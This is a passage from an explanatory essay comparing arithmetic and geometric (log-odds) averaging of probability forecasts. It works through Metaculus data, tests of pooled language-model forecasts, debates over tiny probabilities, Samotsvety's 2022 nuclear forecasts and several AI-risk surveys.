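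A commenter suggested baselines that would be available in advance. If Metaculus asks the same question every year, last year's closing odds could serve as the baseline for this year's forecasts. Forecasts from people who are well calibrated but know little about the subject could also serve as a baseline for the experts' forecasts.

### Is the geometric rule only more extreme?

Mennen attributed the geometric rule's success to underconfidence among the forecasters in these tests. Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, and any rule that made these forecasts more extreme would have scored well. He predicted that the geometric rule would have no advantage over the arithmetic mean if each were extremized by its own best factor.

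The results on Sevilla's 899 questions nearly support his view. The gap in log score between the two rules was 0.022 without extremizing and 0.005 with the best extremizing factor for each. With equal weights instead of recency weights, it shrank from 0.029 to 0.008. So roughly three-quarters of the geometric rule's advantage on Metaculus came from its more extreme forecasts. The arithmetic mean also needed a slightly larger factor, as expected if its forecasts start closer to 50%.

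Sevilla thought the remaining gap suggested that the geometric rule also preserves information from extreme individual forecasts. In an earlier run, the two extremized rules had identical Brier scores and differed only in log score, which fits his interpretation because the log score is more sensitive to extreme forecasts. But a difference of 0.005 is small, and Sevilla's table has no error bars, so it could easily be noise.

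The Metaculus results also provide less evidence than one would expect from the number of tables. The runs with 847 and 899 questions mostly cover the same questions, from a single site whose users can see the community's forecast before giving their own. Simon M's script, which Sevilla adapted, reads each forecast from a grid that runs from 1% to 99%. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 can't appear in the data, so these tests can't show which rule is better for very small probabilities.

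### Forecasts from language models

More recent tests pool forecasts from AI language models, and the two averages again score similarly when the models are reasonably good. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used ForecastBench, a benchmark with questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public data. They sorted 70 models into overlapping groups and formed 1,121 pairs, leaving out the strongest model in each group. The arithmetic mean had a better Brier score than both members of the pair in 66% of cases, compared with 61% for the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean came within 5% of the strongest model's score slightly more often, in 33% of cases compared with 31% for the arithmetic mean.

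In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) built a forecasting agent that searches the web and ran it five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions. The runs often disagreed because different searches turned up different evidence. Averaging the five probabilities improved accuracy, and averaging their log odds instead improved it slightly more. The agent could not submit anything below 2% or above 98%, so this test is even less informative about small probabilities than the Metaculus ones.

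The arithmetic mean did much better when the models were bad. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and did not let them search for information. Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the models might have seen the answers. On the 94 questions free of this problem, the Brier scores were:

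| Models | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large commercial models | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.360 |
| 5 small models run locally | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.378 |

All of these pools scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The arithmetic mean of all 15 models was also no better than chance at ranking the events that happened above those that didn't. The models' forecasts were confident but poorly informed, and the rule that stayed closest to 50% scored least badly. Mennen's explanation applies here in reverse, because the more extreme rule that helps an underconfident group hurts an overconfident one.

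Language models also don't all err in the same direction. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news and forecast separately. They report that language models hedge, often giving something like 60% when the true chance is 85%, and that simple extremizing is often enough for large gains. Undoing a hedge of that size would take an extremizing factor of about 4.3, more than anyone recommended for human forecasters. Murphy tested the opposite correction, a rule that could pull the pooled forecast towards 50% when the five runs disagreed, but the best setting was no pull at all. A separate recalibration step also brought no clear overall gain for Murphy's main model. Anyone pooling model forecasts would therefore need to check their system's record before choosing a factor.

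As on Metaculus, weights can matter more than the choice of average. Peng and colleagues fitted weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half. With fitted weights, the arithmetic pool matched or beat the strongest model in 28% of pairs, up from 6% with equal weights. The log-odds pool improved only from 5% to 7%.

Some of the arithmetic rule's clear lead may come from its ability to correct a general lean towards "yes". The fitted weights did not have to add up to 1, so the arithmetic pool could lower every forecast by the same proportion. The log-odds pool had no constant term and could not make this correction, because two forecasts of 50% always give a pooled forecast of 50%.

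Douven also trained a logistic regression on the older questions. It scored 0.241 on the 94 newer ones, only slightly better than always forecasting 50%, while the arithmetic mean of all 15 models scored 0.313. The regression gave nine of the models negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the pooled forecast, which no average can do.

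## Small probabilities and decisions

The Metaculus tests contain no forecasts below 1%, so people who estimate risks such as nuclear war or human extinction have had to choose an averaging rule by argument. Their choice can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

### One very low forecast

Linch, a commenter on Sevilla's September post, imagined asking three equally trusted people for the chance that a particular problem will shut down an organisation within ten years. They say 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is 3.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.1%. Linch thought using 0.1% was too cavalier. It is well below the usual rate at which organisations close, so nobody would bother to investigate the problem, even though one of the three people sees a 10% chance of failure.

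The arithmetic mean here can't fall below 3.3%, a third of the highest forecast. With the geometric mean of odds for n forecasts, dividing one small forecast by F divides the pooled odds by about the n-th root of F.

| Change to Linch's forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.37% | 0.104% |
| Lowest falls from 0.001% to 0.000001% | 3.37% | 0.010% |
| Lowest falls to zero | 3.37% | 0% |
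| Highest rises from 10% to 20% | 6.70% | 0.136% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest forecast. The geometric mean is zero if any forecast is zero, unless another forecast is 100%. A commenter who strongly favoured the geometric mean also warned that one uninformed forecast close to zero can badly distort it.

### Ord's three decisions

Toby Ord, who devised the Jack, Queen and King example, often preferred the arithmetic mean when he needed a probability to calculate an expected value. Suppose someone can take a sure payoff of 10 or gamble on a prize of 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of success and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, more than the sure payoff. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.04%, which makes the gamble worth about 5, less than the sure payoff.

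Ord then lowered the pessimist's forecast to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to about 0.001%. By that estimate, the sure payoff of 10 is better than even a chance at winning 500,000. Ord thought this was crazy, since the gamble has an expected value of 50,000 if the optimist is right.

His next example seems to count against the arithmetic mean. One expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year, another gives it 0.1%, and the decision depends on how long the institution will last. If the annual risk is constant, the expected lifespan in years is 1 divided by that risk.

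| Method | Annual risk | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the risks | 5.05% | 19.8 years |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.04% | 96 years |
| Average of the two lifespans, 10 and 1,000 years | 0.198% | 505 years |

Ord preferred 505 years. The first two answers wrongly assume a constant risk. As commenters pointed out, each year the institution survives is evidence for the lower estimate. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the risk is 5.05% in the first year, 2.7% after ten years of survival and 0.15% after fifty, and the expected lifespan is exactly 505 years. The arithmetic mean therefore gives the correct risk for the first year but not for later years.

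In Ord's last case, two surveyors estimate the chance that a holiday rental will collapse on any given night. One says 50% and the other says 0.00000000001%, or 1 in 10 trillion. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.00003%, or about 1 in 3 million. Ord said nobody should stay there tonight, even though the expected number of nights before a collapse is very high.

One commenter replied that neither surveyor is believable and that the geometric answer would at least be plausible for a real building. But the commenter's figure for the geometric answer, 0.00022% a night, was about seven times too high. The correct figure gives the building only an 11% chance of collapsing in the next 1,000 years, which is far too reassuring when a surveyor has just given it even odds of lasting the night. The commenter also suggested distrusting both surveyors and starting from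 how often such buildings collapse, which is a better approach.

### Can anyone know that a risk is so small?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere doubted that calibrated people would ever disagree as much as Ord's surveyors. If they did, he argued, one of them had probably seen decisive evidence, such as how a coin had landed. The combined forecast should then be close to the more confident person's, as it is with the geometric mean of odds. Sempere accepted that the arithmetic mean might be safer with experts who can be catastrophically wrong.

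Ord answered that scientists often do report such numbers. They build a model, calculate a probability of 1 in a trillion, and give that as the probability of the event without allowing for a mistake in the model. Sempere suggested interviewing the scientists, showing the transcripts to experienced forecasters, and pooling the forecasters' probabilities instead.

Even a tiny chance of error matters when a probability is this small. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the optimistic surveyor misread a plus sign as a minus, and that the chance of collapse is 1% if so. The overall risk is then at least 1 in 100 million, 100,000 times the surveyor's figure. Correcting the forecast before pooling it would help under either rule, but it matters much more under the geometric one.

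Ord's examples also suggested that the right average depends on the decision. Sevilla disagreed, arguing that the forecasts are evidence about an event and that the best estimate is the probability of the event given all of them, whatever the decision. He thought the spread of the forecasts mattered mainly for deciding whether to look for more information.

Sevilla seems right about a single event. The institution example doesn't contradict him, since the same assumption about the experts gives both 5.05% for the first year and 505 years for the lifespan. But Ord is right that one pooled number isn't enough to calculate a lifespan. Sevilla's principle also gives no reason to choose the geometric mean, because someone could apply it to any pooling rule.

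### Low forecasts and informed forecasts

The arithmetic mean can fail just as badly when the highest forecast is the wrong one. A comment on Mennen's post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, so a ticket for a $10 million jackpot would be worth $100,000. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million, so the ticket would be worth about 50 cents. That is still five times too high if the nine are right, and the median would be better than either average.

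Another commenter replied with a case that has the same ten forecasts. The question is whether, within a year, you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and guess 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Here the tenth person is the one to believe.

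An expert can give a very low probability without having strong evidence, as Mennen's example of 20 coin flips shows. One expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about 1 in a million, and another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. Only the second expert is claiming to know something unusual about the coin. For that sequence, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.03%.

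This also limits what we can learn from the simulation posted in reply to Mennen, which favoured averaging log odds. The simulated probability started at 50%, so the forecasts furthest from 50% tended to be the best informed. Averaging log odds had a bigger advantage the more the situation changed. These forecasters were calibrated, though Mennen at first misread the model and thought they were overconfident.

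The result is good evidence for the geometric rule when people start near 50% and follow the same news. For a rare event, people start far lower. If everyone had started at 1 in a million, a forecast of 10% would be furthest from the start, so the simulation doesn't show that the lowest forecast deserves the most trust.

### One right model or several partial views

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the estimates is correct, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which is which. A commenter in a later debate illustrated this with a game. You toss a fair coin and a biased one, and win if both land heads. The biased coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The arithmetic mean of the two chances is 25%, which implies an average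 gain of $5 per game. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which implies an average loss of $11. Anyone who played many times, with a new biased coin each time, would win a quarter of the games and gain $5 per game on average.

Sevilla accepted this argument, so his October flowchart made an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. One of his examples was a pair of forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one assuming it will come from methods like today's language models and the other assuming it will come from emulated brains. All-things-considered views differ from such models because each person may be partly right and may already have allowed for the others' arguments.

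The distinction is hard to apply, as an exchange between Sevilla and Vasco Grilo showed. Grilo had estimated extinction risk by fitting several probability distributions to the same data. The results differed by many orders of magnitude, and he used the median. Sevilla thought the mean was more appropriate because most of the uncertainty came from the possibility that extreme disasters are much more common than the other distributions imply, and the priority was to rule that out. Sevilla still advised reporting both figures. Grilo kept the median but wanted someone to test the methods on similar problems.

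The choice of averaging method can change an estimate by a factor of hundreds. If three distributions gave risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean would be about 1 in 3,000, while the median and the geometric mean of odds would both be about 1 in a million. If only one distribution can be right, the arithmetic mean is the better choice, but distributions that fit the data badly should get less weight.

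Grilo later pointed out that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and that a person's judgement is a kind of model. Sevilla replied, speculatively, that the important factor is how much the forecasters' information differs. Forecasters in real groups usually differ in both information and assumptions, so his distinction often doesn't determine which rule to use.

### Nuclear forecasts in 2022

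After Russia invaded Ukraine, some people in London wondered whether to leave. In March, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record in public tournaments, pooled eight people's estimates of the chance of dying in London in a nuclear explosion within a month. The group removed the highest and lowest forecasts, then took the geometric mean of the odds, citing Sevilla's post.

Without the highest and lowest forecasts, the geometric mean of odds gave a risk of 24 in a million. With all eight forecasts, it would have given 3.1 in a million, because the lowest was only 1 in 10 billion. The highest was 112.5 in a million, so the arithmetic mean of all eight must have been at least 14 in a million. The other six ranged from 7 to 61 in a million, which suggests that the arithmetic mean was above 25 in a million. Removing the two extremes therefore brought the geometric mean much closer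 to the arithmetic mean.

For someone with 50 years left to live, a risk of 24 in a million reduces life expectancy by about ten hours, compared with 1.4 hours for a risk of 3.1 in a million. Samotsvety did not recommend leaving, because of the lost work and disruption. The advice would probably have been the same under any of these averages, since even the highest forecast implied a loss of only about two days.

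In October, Samotsvety (2022) published an update with all seven forecasters' individual answers, so we can work out what the other rules would have given. The group again removed the highest and lowest answers to each question before taking a geometric mean.

| Question | Published | Arithmetic mean of all seven | Geometric mean of odds of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month | 5.3% | 8.2% | 4.0% |
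| If so, nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine within another month | 2.5% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| If so, London is hit within another month | 14% | 30% | 22% |
| All three steps, multiplied | 0.019% | 0.21% | 0.011% |
| London is hit in October, asked directly | 0.066% | 0.20% | 0.020% |

For the three steps together, the arithmetic mean gives about eleven times the published figure. That difference is larger than the threefold gap between the published answers in the last two rows, which Sempere, who wrote up the forecasts, thought was fairly normal for events below 1%.

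On the direct question, each average depended heavily on one person's forecast. The highest forecast, 1%, accounts for about 70% of the arithmetic mean. The lowest was 1 in 100 million, and leaving it out would raise the geometric mean from 0.02% to 0.10%. Removing both extremes protects against either person being badly wrong, but it loses information if one of them knew something the others didn't.

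The choice of average had already come up when a nuclear expert reviewed the March forecast and gave an estimate about ten times as high. Samotsvety attributed a factor of 1.5 to 3 of the difference to how the expert pooled Rodriguez's estimates. For Rodriguez's figures on a US-Russia nuclear exchange, the arithmetic mean is 0.38% a year and the geometric mean of odds is 0.13%.

### Estimates of AI risk

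In a 2022 essay, the health economist Froolow estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI system. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps leading to catastrophe. Froolow then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds of the results was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

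The choice of average mattered because Froolow was entering a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans. The geometric figure was below 3% and the arithmetic figure was well above it.

Froolow described the 5,000 results as possible worlds, 7.6% of which had a risk above 35%. A critic pointed out that these high-risk worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the chance of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%. The objection is correct because if the results are the risks in worlds we might live in, the overall probability is their arithmetic mean.

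Another critic objected to combining different people's answers. Suppose Aida gives each step a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each one 99%. Their own estimates of catastrophe are then 1 in a million and 94%. The arithmetic mean of these is 47%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%. Picking one of their answers at random for each step lowers even the arithmetic mean to 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes some of Aida's low numbers. Mixing answers this way makes sense only if people who are optimistic about one step are no more likely than others to be optimistic about the next.

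In response, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers together and then averaged across respondents.

| Method | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers combined at random | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Combining answers at random lowered the estimates by less than half, while the choice of average changed them by a factor of six or more. When Froolow dropped the most extreme answers, the highest and lowest 10% for each question, the geometric figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Answers of 0% and 100% have no usable log odds, so Froolow changed them to 1% and 99%. As a result, someone who said 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who said 100%. Froolow defended the geometric mean only weakly and thought the spread of possible risks mattered more than any average.

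The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, used medians instead of means. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Medians prevent a single extreme forecast from determining the result, but they can hide a minority who give much higher probabilities. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 1 in a million, although at least one of them gave it 10%. If about 90 superforecasters answered, the arithmetic mean was at least 0.1%, more than a thousand times the median.

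Some disagreements about AI may be too deep for any average to summarise well. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the two figures is 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

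The participants worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. If they still disagree after hearing each other's evidence, the cause is more likely to be rival views of the world than private information. That is closer to the case in which one model is right, which favours the arithmetic mean of 10.1%. But that figure gives the two groups equal weight. If the sceptics were nine times as likely to be right, the weighted arithmetic mean would be 2.1%.
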